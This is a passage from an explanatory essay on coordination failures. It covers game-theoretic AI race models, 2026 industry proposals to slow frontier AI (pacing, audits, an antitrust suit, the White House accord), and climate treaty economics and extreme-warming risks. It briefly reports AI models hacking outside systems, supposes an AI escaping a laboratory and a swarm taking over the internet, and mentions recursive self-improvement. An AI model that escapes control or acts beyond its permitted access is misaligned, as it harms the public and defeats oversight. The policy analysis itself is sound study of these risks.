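| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

In every column of the table, the outcome is safest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. They then all choose the same level of safety. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to compensate, and a leader that knows its rival is close has to cut them to stay ahead. The paper calls this an information hazard, which is a case where true information can do harm.

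The result complicates the case for more openness between rivals, because openness can make both sides less careful if it shows that the race is close. But the paper also points out that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that lowers enmity. Information about danger is different from information about capability. The model takes the danger as known, so it cannot show the benefit of learning that a certain method is unsafe.

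Extra teams usually raise the chance of disaster. With five teams instead of two, the gap between the best and the second best tends to be smaller, so the leader has less room for caution. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. Extra teams then make the winner more likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to take risks. For example, at half enmity, with capabilities between 0 and 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

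The formula implies that reducing enmity, for instance through shared technology or joint projects, or merging teams would lower the risk. It also implies that a bigger lead makes the leader safer, which is one argument for US export controls on AI chips. However, a bigger lead helps only if the leader uses it to work on safety, and the controls may increase the follower's enmity.

### What the model leaves out

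The model's most important assumption is that a team can remove all risk by choosing s = 1. Every disaster in the model therefore results from racing, and perfect cooperation would prevent them all. But if nobody knows how to make a very capable AI safe, a single careful developer could still cause a disaster. The 67% is not evidence of how much of the actual risk coordination could remove, because the model assumes that coordination could remove all of it.

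In the model, safety measures also always slow a team down. In *ai arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that AI must be safe in at least some ways to work in the real world, and suggested adding a government regulator. Both changes would make the race less dangerous. Letting each team's capability change, rather than keeping it fixed, would make the race more dangerous. A company that uses its best AI system to build the next one may see its lead grow, which gives a follower more reason to hurry.

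Two newer models fill some of the gaps. Abraham and colleagues model a race that runs for many rounds. Their model has no enmity term, but the difference in payoff between finishing first and second has a similar effect. Both this model and Armstrong and colleagues' imply that restraint is easier when less depends on who wins. Root's 2026 model adds sabotage, which Armstrong and colleagues leave out. A follower that can slow the leader by attacking it does not need to cut its own safety to catch up, although the attacks could themselves be dangerous. None of the three models includes disagreement about the danger, which can keep a race going even when everyone would prefer to stop.

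### Evidence that rivalry changes conduct

Outsiders can rarely tell how careful a company would have been without rivals, but they can more easily check its written policies. Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is partly reasonable, because one company's extra caution does little good once a rival has released a system with the same risks. But if every developer had such a clause, the least careful one could set the standard for all.

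In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitments to pause unilaterally. Game theory would predict this decision from a company that expects its rivals to carry on, since it would bear all the disadvantages of pausing and prevent only a small part of the danger. The timing does not prove that competition caused the decision.

On 29 September 2026 the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). This fits the theory that competition lowers safety but doesn't confirm it, because managers also ignore warnings in industries with little competition.

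In mid-September, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars. Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that the likely market reaction to a slowdown gave them a strong reason not to slow down, even if they sincerely believed they should. AI stocks fell that week after the companies' leaders called for a slowdown.

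AI research is speeding up, so a company that delays its work loses more progress than it once would have. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to ABC News, METR estimated in November 2026 that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI. At that speed, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a twelve-week delay did before. The estimate is not evidence that anyone has become less careful.

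Rivalry can also raise standards. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, describes a "race to the top". Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He has an obvious interest in this account, but one recent case supports it. When Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, OpenAI said within days that it would follow. Competition seems most likely to help with practices that recruits and customers can see and that take little time, whereas the race model is about precautions that take longer.

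### The September 2026 proposals

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. When people first called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how dangerous models would behave. He now thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spend the time on alignment (making AI behave as people intend).

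His plan has three steps. Each frontier company would admit outside evaluators who could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments. Finally, the democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list the four levels of international agreement that he describes, starting with the most feasible:

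1. A ban on certain narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons.
2. Tests of models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body.
3. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human help.
4. Full pacing or even a pause, with substantial limits on the overall rate of AI development.

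The agreements that are easiest to reach would do the least to slow the race. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would reduce misuse, but a developer could comply and still lose control of its system. Tests before release would catch some dangerous models, but companies also run models internally before releasing them. Only agreements at the third and fourth levels would directly reduce what a party gains by rushing.

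For the third level, Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and make everyone much safer. He compares it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country its deterrent. The comparison holds if a modest lead in AI gives only a modest advantage. A country with a few hundred extra missiles still could not safely attack, but a country that secretly kept its AI improving at full speed might build up a decisive lead.

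The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI) agreed within 24 hours that development should slow. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that pacing would be worth the downsides and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He also postponed OpenAI's sale of shares, citing safety. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Even one company's opposition matters, because a single well-funded company that keeps racing can give the others a reason to do the same.

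Martin says that the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. That description fits a stag hunt better, because an assurance would not help in a prisoner's dilemma. The companies' later actions are better evidence of which game they are in than their endorsements, which cannot show this because companies in either game would say publicly that they favoured joint restraint.

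### The antitrust dispute and the White House accord

Competition law was the first obstacle. An agreement between rivals to improve their products more slowly looks like a cartel, whatever its purpose. Amodei wrote that companies would need a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The term means protecting a company's position from competitors.

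On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products in breach of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels. They want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged conduct. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, contains no leaked documents, and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

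The order of events may hurt the companies. Two days after Amodei wrote that a waiver would be necessary, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present this as proof that the companies knew about the legal risk and went ahead.

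Whatever the court decides, the case makes coordination harder by giving companies a legal reason not to ask their rivals whether they will slow down. A law that set the same limit for every company would largely avoid this problem, because each would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its competitors.

President Trump chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino describes its four layers of control: companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of it. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

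The accord creates no new legal requirements and doesn't limit the speed of AI development. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". A promise without penalties changes nothing in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, but in a stag hunt, audits could still help by showing each company that the others were being careful. How much they help depends on who sees the results. Two weeks before the accord, Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, had warned that independent auditing would remain voluntary and under company control until companies' commitments were firm and public.

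Zuckerberg could oppose a coordinated slowdown and still sign the accord, because nothing in it required Meta to slow down.

### What the companies delayed

The clearest act of restraint came from Anthropic, which announced on 30 November that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress by January was not good enough. He wrote that six weeks is "very substantial" in a race between companies that are so close (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

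The company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A pause in releases slows sales more than research, because the developer can still use its unreleased models.

These steps count against the simplest version of the theory, in which nobody gives up anything unless the others do. They fit the race model better, because in that model a leader can use its lead to work on safety and still win. If Anthropic was three months ahead, the six-week delay used half of its lead. But a company may have several reasons for a delay, and outsiders cannot tell how much of that time Anthropic would have needed anyway. Investors did not seem to mind the delay, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, although one day's trading is weak evidence.

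The other measure better shows the disadvantage of acting alone. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei himself recommended waiting 60 to 90 days. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors and the need to keep pace with rivals. The gap is some of the most direct evidence that rivalry lowers safety, because Amodei gave both figures in the same essay. It is not conclusive, since he calls the wait an experiment and says it may grow longer.

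Olle Häggström, a critic who wants AI development to stop, finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. In his response to the September essay, he compared the AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to about 50 km/h. He corrects the slower speed to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He assumes that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and the level of capability that worries him.

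On that assumption, six of the 14-day waits that Anthropic adopted alone would add up to 84 days, less than a quarter of the extra year that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited. Six waits of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended would add up to between 12 and 18 months, which is about enough to meet his goal if every leading company follows the recommendation.

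In his November essay, Amodei therefore calls for laws requiring companies to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit resident evaluators. He also proposes limiting how fast AI may improve itself and pacing the frontier as a whole. Under the pacing proposal, the law would block the training or use of models that passed certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. He still thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

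### The United States and China

The two governments agreed on very little. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed these steps in his November essay. The hotline is a specific measure, while "further cooperation" is a statement of intent, and neither commits either country to slow down, test its models or admit inspectors.

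By 2 October Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). His administration's first priority in AI is staying ahead of China. A government that values its lead above all else and thinks the danger is small will race regardless of what the other side does.

A hotline could still be useful. If an AI system escaped from a laboratory and spread across borders, early warning would help both countries contain it, and each would be less likely to mistake the other's accident for an attack. A hotline could also bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer, since honest reports of serious incidents would give them the same evidence. But neither government is obliged to report honestly, and a government in a race would want to hide an embarrassing failure.

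Amodei's position shows how hard the next step would be. He wants the US to pursue safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. In the race model, the controls help if they widen a careful leader's lead. But China could see the same policy as a request to accept second place, and Salib doubts that China would take a deal that made second place permanent.

### Critics of the slowdown

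Some critics think the leading companies are protecting themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that "a handful of the most powerful labs based in one country" would set the rules for everyone, protected by an antitrust waiver. Huamani and Chan quote him as saying that the more consequential the technology, the less acceptable this is. The administration's remark about moats is a version of the same complaint.

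The complaint is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. A speed limit on the most advanced models would work against a monopoly, because it would hold back the leaders and give companies like Cohere time to catch up. Audits and resident evaluators, however, cost a small company a larger share of its revenue than they cost OpenAI. Applying requirements only above a high threshold of capability would reduce that burden, but it would not address Gomez's point about who writes the rules. A waiver that let competitors meet in private could also easily lead to agreements on prices or customers.

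Others doubt that the danger justifies slowing down. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face incident, and Amodei accepts that the economic damage was minimal. His forecast that a swarm could take over the internet within a year extrapolates from one serious case and several milder ones. More people could also die of disease if AI is delayed. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If the chance of disaster is small enough, all the companies may prefer the race to a slowdown, in which case there is no coordination failure to solve.

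This objection does not defeat the case for a modest slowdown. Delaying medical progress by a year would lead to many deaths, but an existential catastrophe would kill far more people and could not be reversed. The trade-off depends on how much a year's delay would lower the risk. Amodei claims it would do so greatly, but nobody has tested that judgement. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks a coordinated slowdown is possible in theory but highly unrealistic in the current state of the world. She would rather have governments hold companies responsible for the risks of their technology and limit their access to electricity and water.

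Another criticism is that talk of a race helps create one. Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, says that comparing AI to an arms race turns China into an "existential adversary", a concern similar to Babic and Wong's worry about mistrust. The race model can be used to measure this effect because it includes enmity, an attitude that leaders can influence. In the two-team example above, raising enmity from half to full increases the average chance of disaster from 42% to 67% with no change in the technology.

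This criticism could also be made of Amodei. He argues for cooperation with China, but also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which amounts to a high value of e. He may be right about the consequences of an authoritarian state winning. But the companies' small leads and the money invested in them would keep them competing even if everyone stopped using the word "race", so a law that applied to all of them would probably slow them more than a change of language.

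## Climate: why states free-ride and how bad the worst outcomes could be

No legislature can bind every state, so a climate treaty has to make membership worth more to each country than staying out. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, points out that a state can take a treaty-breaker to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can make the offender defend itself or accept the punishment. Economists call a treaty that holds together under these conditions self-enforcing.

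### How many countries a treaty can hold

Barrett (1998) worked out in *A Theory of International Cooperation* how large a self-enforcing treaty can be. Suppose ten countries can each cut emissions at a cost of 5, and each cut benefits every country by 2. If z countries cut, each of them gets 2z − 5 and each of the others gets 2z. A country that cuts alone loses 3, so none does. If all ten cut, each gets 15.

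In Barrett's model, countries first decide whether to sign a climate agreement. The signatories then choose whatever is best for them as a group, while the outsiders decide separately and never cut emissions.

| Signatories | Payoff to each signatory if they cut | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 9 | 13 | 18 |
| 10 | 15 | none left |

If only two countries sign, each would lose by cutting, so neither cuts and everyone gets 0. If three sign, each gets 1, and none wants to leave because the other two would then stop cutting and the leaver would get 0. No other country wants to join, because it gets 6 as an outsider and would get only 3 as a fourth signatory. The ten countries therefore gain 45 in total, out of a possible 150.

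The stable number of signatories is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. Here that ratio is 5/2, so three countries sign. Barrett assumes that every signatory keeps its word, so the problem is getting countries to sign. He points out that although cutting emissions is a prisoner's dilemma, signing the treaty is a game of chicken, because each country wants a coalition to exist but would rather others formed it.

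If all ten countries signed, they could not credibly threaten to abandon every cut when one of them left, because the other nine would get 13 each by carrying on and nothing by carrying out the threat. A milder punishment, in which a country that broke the agreement had to cut alone for a year while the rest made no cuts, would also fail. The other nine would get 2 each that year, against 15 if they forgave the offender immediately, so they would forgive it. With only three countries, the punishers would get 2 each instead of 1, and the threat would be credible.

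In the model, large treaties also succeed when countries have little to gain from them. If a cut cost 19 instead of 5, a treaty signed by all ten countries would be stable, but each country would gain only 1 from full cooperation.

Barrett leaves out differences between countries in size, wealth and exposure to warming. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) reviews models in which each further cut in emissions costs more than the last. In the standard version, at most three countries sign an agreement, whatever the costs and benefits. Many actual environmental agreements have far more members, a mismatch that economists have called a paradox.

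Harstad offers one way out, which depends on how long a treaty lasts. Countries invest less in clean technology when the next negotiation is close, because a country that has already invested can cut emissions cheaply and will be asked to cut more. A long treaty avoids this problem, but if one country stays out, the others may sign only a short one in the hope that it will join next time. Everyone then suffers from the low investment, so staying out is less attractive and the coalition can be larger than three countries.

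### Kyoto and Paris

Only 37 countries committed to the demanding emissions cuts in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, and one of them, Canada, withdrew in 2011. Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* gives the average target for the first period, 2008 to 2012, as a 5% cut from 1990 levels. Barrett noted at the time that Kyoto had no way to deter free-riders, whereas the Montreal Protocol had trade sanctions.

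The Paris Agreement of 2015 includes nearly every country, but each one chooses its own target and updates it every five years. Harstad describes a choice between deep, narrow agreements and broad, shallow ones. Paris avoided Kyoto's participation problem largely by letting countries promise what they were already willing to do. Its designers hoped that regular public reviews would lead countries to raise their pledges. That could work in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma it could work only if a poor record harmed a government in some way.

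Two treaties are too few to test a theory, as Harstad admits. But neither treaty looks like what full cooperation would produce.

### Trade penalties

In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" to discourage free-riding. Members would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his simulations, a club with no tariffs collapsed, but small tariffs held together a large club that cut emissions substantially. High carbon prices were harder to sustain.

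In the ten-country example, joining always costs a country 3, so a tariff penalty above 3 makes joining worthwhile. Suppose each member's tariff costs each outsider 0.5. With three members, an outsider loses only 1.5 and stays out, but with seven it loses 3.5, so the remaining three countries do better to join. As with the Montreal Protocol, the result is something like a stag hunt, but somebody has to assemble the first seven members. The example ignores the tariff's cost to members, who pay more for imports and may face retaliation.

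The closest existing measure is the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, whose charges apply to imports from 2026. Importers of goods such as steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser have to buy certificates for the emissions from producing those goods, at a price linked to the EU's carbon market. They can deduct any carbon price already paid abroad. A government whose steelmakers export to the EU can therefore charge them a carbon price itself and keep money that would otherwise go to the EU.

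The charge is much weaker than Nordhaus's tariff. It applies only to a few goods sold to the EU, in proportion to their emissions, so a country that exports little steel to Europe has almost no reason to change its policy. It has still caused resentment. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), published by the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that many developing countries complained about the charge at the November 2026 climate conference. A poor exporter can see it as protectionism by countries that grew rich on coal.

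### The position in late 2026

Each year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares what governments have promised with what their temperature goals require. According to its *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), the world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) in 2025, about the same as the year before. It is now too late to hold warming to 1.5°C without a substantial overshoot. On the best remaining path, warming would peak at 1.7–1.8°C, with only about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100.

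| Change in emissions from 2025 levels | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Current pledges, fully kept | −5 to −8% | −11 to −15% |
| Needed to stay below 2°C | −11% | −24% |
| Needed for the best remaining 1.5°C path | −18% | −45% |

Warming would reach 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, or 2.6°C if every country kept its pledge, according to ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026). The world has already warmed by about 1.4°C. The 2.8°C projection is unchanged from 2025 and down from UNEP's 3.1°C in 2024, though PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) attributes part of that fall to changes in method. According to Dawn, the world was heading for around 4°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement.

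COP31, held in Antalya, Turkey, in November, overran by two days and failed to agree on its main text, the "Antalya pact". According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the pact, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Chatterjee and Kung blame the EU, which they say threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. UN climate decisions need consensus, so the most reluctant countries can limit what the rest agree on. Outside the formal talks, about 80 countries signed up to a target of getting 35% of final energy use from electricity by 2035. Such coalitions can act without the reluctant countries, but they have no penalties for members that miss the target.

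The United States sent no delegation for the second year running. In January 2026, President Trump ordered the country to leave 66 international bodies and treaties, including the UN climate convention, and on 27 January its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect (WRI, *STATEMENT*, 2026). It leaves the convention on 27 February 2027, according to the UN treaty notice *United States of America* (2026). UNEP's lead author expects the change in US policy to add about 0.1°C to warming by 2100.

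Democratic politicians at COP31, encouraged by their midterm victory, promised that the US would return to the Paris Agreement "with humility" (Volcovici, 2026, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*). Other governments have reason to be cautious. The US approved the agreement in 2016, left under Trump, rejoined in February 2021 and has now left again, according to Harvard Law School. The threat of losing a partner's cooperation is a weak deterrent if that partner may reverse its policy every four years anyway.

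### Is free-riding the real obstacle?

The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued in 2020 that free-riding explains much less of climate politics than most scholars assume. They found that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do or whether a treaty deals with free-riding. They think the main conflict is within each country, between those who would lose from climate policy, such as coal companies and their workers, and those who would benefit. Policy is weak where the losers are strong enough to block it.

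The right remedy depends on whether free-riding or domestic opposition is preventing emissions cuts. Suppose a cut would cost a country 1 and bring it a benefit of 2. The country gains even if it acts alone, but if the whole cost falls on an industry with a veto, the industry will block the cut. Compensating the industry might solve this problem, but a treaty that dealt with free-riding would not.

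Amanda Kennard and Keith Schnakenberg replied in 2023 that the evidence does not count against the theory of collective action, because the theory does not require governments to respond to one another. The ten-country example supports them. Outside a treaty, a country loses 3 by cutting emissions however many of the other nine do, so a government that ignores what the others do is behaving as a prisoner's dilemma predicts.

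The reply saves the theory from refutation but doesn't show that it is right, because both explanations predict weak policy, as Aklin and Mildenberger say themselves. A better test is what a country wants others to do. A free-rider wants everyone else to cut emissions, but the present US government seems to want the opposite. Trump has called global warming the "greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world" (Gelles and Friedman 2026, *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*), and the climate scientist Bill Hare told the Associated Press that US diplomacy was trying to make other countries pull back too. Hare is a critic of the policy, but if he is right, this is not free-riding. The position of a government that sees no benefit in anyone's cuts and wants to sell fossil fuels is closer to deadlock, and no treaty among equals would satisfy it.

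Other countries' behaviour is harder to interpret. According to the UNEP report, US emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, while all the other top 20 economies cut their emissions or slowed the growth in them. This is consistent both with countries acting for domestic reasons and with a coalition large enough to survive one departure.

The two accounts can both be true. Harstad's models treat each country as a single benevolent decision-maker and leave out elections and lobbying. A powerful fossil fuel industry would make cutting emissions harder politically than the economic cost alone would, so each country would do even less than the models predict. Domestic conflict can explain why a country does less than its own interest requires, while free-riding explains why acting fully on that interest would still be too little for the world.

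### What cheap clean energy changes

The benefit of cutting emissions depends on the climate, but better technology has made cuts much cheaper. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that electricity from new large solar plants became about 90% cheaper between 2010 and 2023. UNEP reports that since 2015 solar and wind have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Emissions grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since.

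In the ten-country example, a cost below 2 ends the dilemma, because each country then gains from cutting whatever the others do. At a cost of 1.9, all ten cut without a treaty and get 18.1 each. But a smaller drop in cost can weaken a treaty. At a cost of 3, cutting is worthwhile for signatories even if there are only two of them, so the stable coalition shrinks from three countries to two and the total gain falls from 45 to 34. The fall comes from the model's all-or-nothing choices, and in practice cheaper technology should lead to more cuts. The largest change comes when clean energy becomes cheaper than fossil fuel for the country that buys it.

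Much electricity generation has reached that point, but steel, aviation and farming mostly have not. Even where clean power is cheaper to build, the owners of existing coal plants lose money when it replaces them, so domestic conflict can continue after the international dilemma is resolved. Harstad adds that clean technology makes promises more credible, since a country with plenty of renewable energy has less to gain by breaking its word and burning coal.

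Removing CO2 from the air is the hardest case. The best remaining 1.5°C path needs about 320 billion tonnes of removal this century, more than five years of current emissions. Solar farms earn money by selling electricity, but burying CO2 earns little unless a government pays for it, and most of the benefit goes to other countries. Governments therefore face a prisoner's dilemma over removal that cheap solar power will not solve.

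### Paths to extreme harm

Free-riding would be harmful but not catastrophic if warming were sure to stay mild. The case for treating it as an existential risk depends on outcomes much worse than the central projection, and on a chain of events leading from heat to the collapse of societies.

The climate could respond more strongly than expected. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2. In *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, Kemp (2023) reports that the latest ranges from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate, are 2.5–4°C (likely) and 2–5°C (very likely). If warming rose in proportion to sensitivity, a path that led to 2.8°C at a sensitivity of 3°C would lead to about 4.7°C at a sensitivity of 5°C. The oceans warm slowly, so much of the extra warming would come after 2100.

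Kemp puts the chance that a doubling of CO2 causes at least 4.5°C of warming at 18%. That looks high compared with the IPCC ranges, which imply chances of roughly 17% for more than 4°C and 5% for more than 5°C, if warming is about as likely to fall above each range as below it. He also cites Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman's estimate of about a 10% chance of exceeding 6°C at a concentration of 700 parts per million, and says the newer ranges would lower it slightly.

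Tipping points, thresholds beyond which a change in part of the climate system keeps itself going, could add to the damage. The assessment that Kemp cites covers 16 parts of the climate system that could tip. Six are likely to do so at between 1.5 and 2°C of warming, including tropical coral reefs and the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica. The ice sheets would take centuries or longer to melt, which gives people time to move, but the loss would be practically irreversible. In one simple model, low clouds over the oceans could break up and add about 8°C of warming, but at CO2 concentrations nearly three times today's. Cheaper renewables have made the emissions needed to reach that level less likely.

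Food is the most plausible link between a hotter climate and mass death. In 2025, Andrew Hultgren and colleagues estimated that each additional degree of warming lowers the world's capacity to produce food by about 120 calories per person per day, or 4.4% of current consumption, even after farmers adapt. Warming from today's 1.4°C to 2.8°C would mean a loss of about 6%. That would be serious for poor households but far too small to starve the world, especially if yields keep rising for other reasons.

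Bad harvests in several major farming regions in the same year would be more dangerous than a gradual decline in yields. Governments then tend to ban food exports to protect their own people, which is another coordination failure because the bans raise prices everywhere and encourage further bans. Rice exporters responded this way in 2007 and 2008.

Hunger and displacement could lead to war. Kemp says climate change can worsen conflicts where governments are weak and ethnic divisions are deep, but nobody knows whether this would hold at much higher temperatures. In past crises, politics seems to have mattered at least as much as the weather. The Maya city of Caracol survived one drought with little sign of breakdown, but a similar drought coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis when war and inequality had already weakened the city.

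### Weitzman and Nordhaus on unlikely losses

Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, argued in 2009 that the worst climate outcomes, though unlikely, could dominate the calculation of how much governments should spend on prevention. This depends on whether the size of the loss grows faster than its probability shrinks as outcomes get worse.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing 10, and each further loss is ten times larger but only five times less likely. The expected losses are then

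(10% × 10) + (2% × 100) + (0.4% × 1,000) + … = 1 + 2 + 4 + …

and the total has no limit. If each loss were twenty times less likely than the one before, the terms would be 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the total would be only 2. Statisticians say that the probabilities in the first case have a fat tail.

Weitzman had two reasons to expect the dangerous case. First, scientists have never observed a rapid doubling of CO2, so they have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data, and uncertainty about the spread makes the tail fatter. Second, in standard economic formulas, the harm from each further loss grows without limit as people get closer to having nothing.

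Nordhaus replied that the infinite result holds only under special assumptions about the tail and about people's aversion to risk. Taken literally, it would justify spending almost everything to prevent any tiny chance of ruin, including an asteroid strike or an accident in a physics laboratory, and no society does that. He also found that a catastrophe in his own climate model required a combination of high climate sensitivity, severe damage from warming, and governments that failed to respond as the evidence came in.

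Losses do have a limit, since humanity cannot lose more than everything. The total is therefore finite, but it depends heavily on where the limit is. In the fat-tailed example, stopping after four terms gives 15 and stopping after eight gives 255. Weitzman accepted that nobody should take infinity literally, but he maintained that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis of climate policy can be badly wrong if it ignores the tail. Nordhaus's criticism does not refute that weaker claim. But the argument is not specific to climate change, because poorly understood technologies could have fat tails too. Nordhaus's hope that governments will correct course also depends on cooperation that has been missing so far.

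### Could climate change cause extinction?

*Climate Endgame*, a 2022 paper by Luke Kemp and colleagues, called for much more research on the worst cases. It defined a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. The paper gave no probability for this or for extinction, but argued that such outcomes are plausible enough to study and that scientists have neglected them. Kemp's 2023 chapter gives some evidence of neglect. In a survey of 234 IPCC authors, more than 60% of respondents expected at least 3°C of warming by 2100, but fewer than 10% of the mentions of temperature rise in IPCC reports concern 3°C or more.

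John Halstead, a researcher on global risks, reached a much more reassuring conclusion the same year. He built several models of the direct risk of extinction from climate change and struggled to get it above 1 in 100,000. He argued that the highest emissions have become unlikely, and that even after extreme warming large parts of the world would still be cool enough to live in and farm. Mammals also survived much hotter periods in the distant past.

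Kemp would answer that the speed of warming matters as well as its level. Temperatures more than 6°C above pre-industrial levels last occurred about 50 million years ago, long before humans existed, and the world took far longer to reach them than it would now. This is a good reason to doubt that societies would cope, but a weaker reason to expect extinction, since survivors would need only some places where they could grow food.

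Much of the disagreement between Kemp and Halstead arises because they assess different events. Within the three layers of defence, Kemp's evidence mostly concerns the chance that warming starts a catastrophe and that the catastrophe becomes global, while Halstead's concerns the last step, from global catastrophe to extinction. Halstead's low figure also covers only direct effects, whereas Kemp expects most of the danger to come from climate change combined with war, disease or the failure of states.

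Kemp criticises earlier estimates, including Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance of existential catastrophe from climate change, partly because Ord's definition depends on what one thinks humanity's potential is. But Kemp also says studies that call warming an existential threat never explain how it would lead to mass death. Until somebody describes that path and explains why survivors could not recover, the evidence supports treating climate change more as a possible global catastrophe and a contributor to other risks than as a likely cause of extinction.

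Recent studies have changed this picture only a little. In January 2025 the UK's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and the University of Exeter published a risk table that paired warming of 3°C by 2050 with more than 4 billion deaths. That figure defines a category of severity and was not modelled from how people would die, so it is poor evidence of how likely that many deaths are. In the same year, Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues found that in climate models run beyond 2100, the Atlantic currents that warm northern Europe eventually shut down in 70% of the high-emission runs and 25% of the low-emission ones. This is better evidence that warming could trigger a major tipping point, though it is not direct evidence about deaths. According to UNEP's 2026 report, the risk of irreversible change grows with each extra year above 1.5°C as well as with each fraction of a degree, so a long overshoot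 is dangerous even if temperatures later come down.

### Solar geoengineering: when one state can do too much

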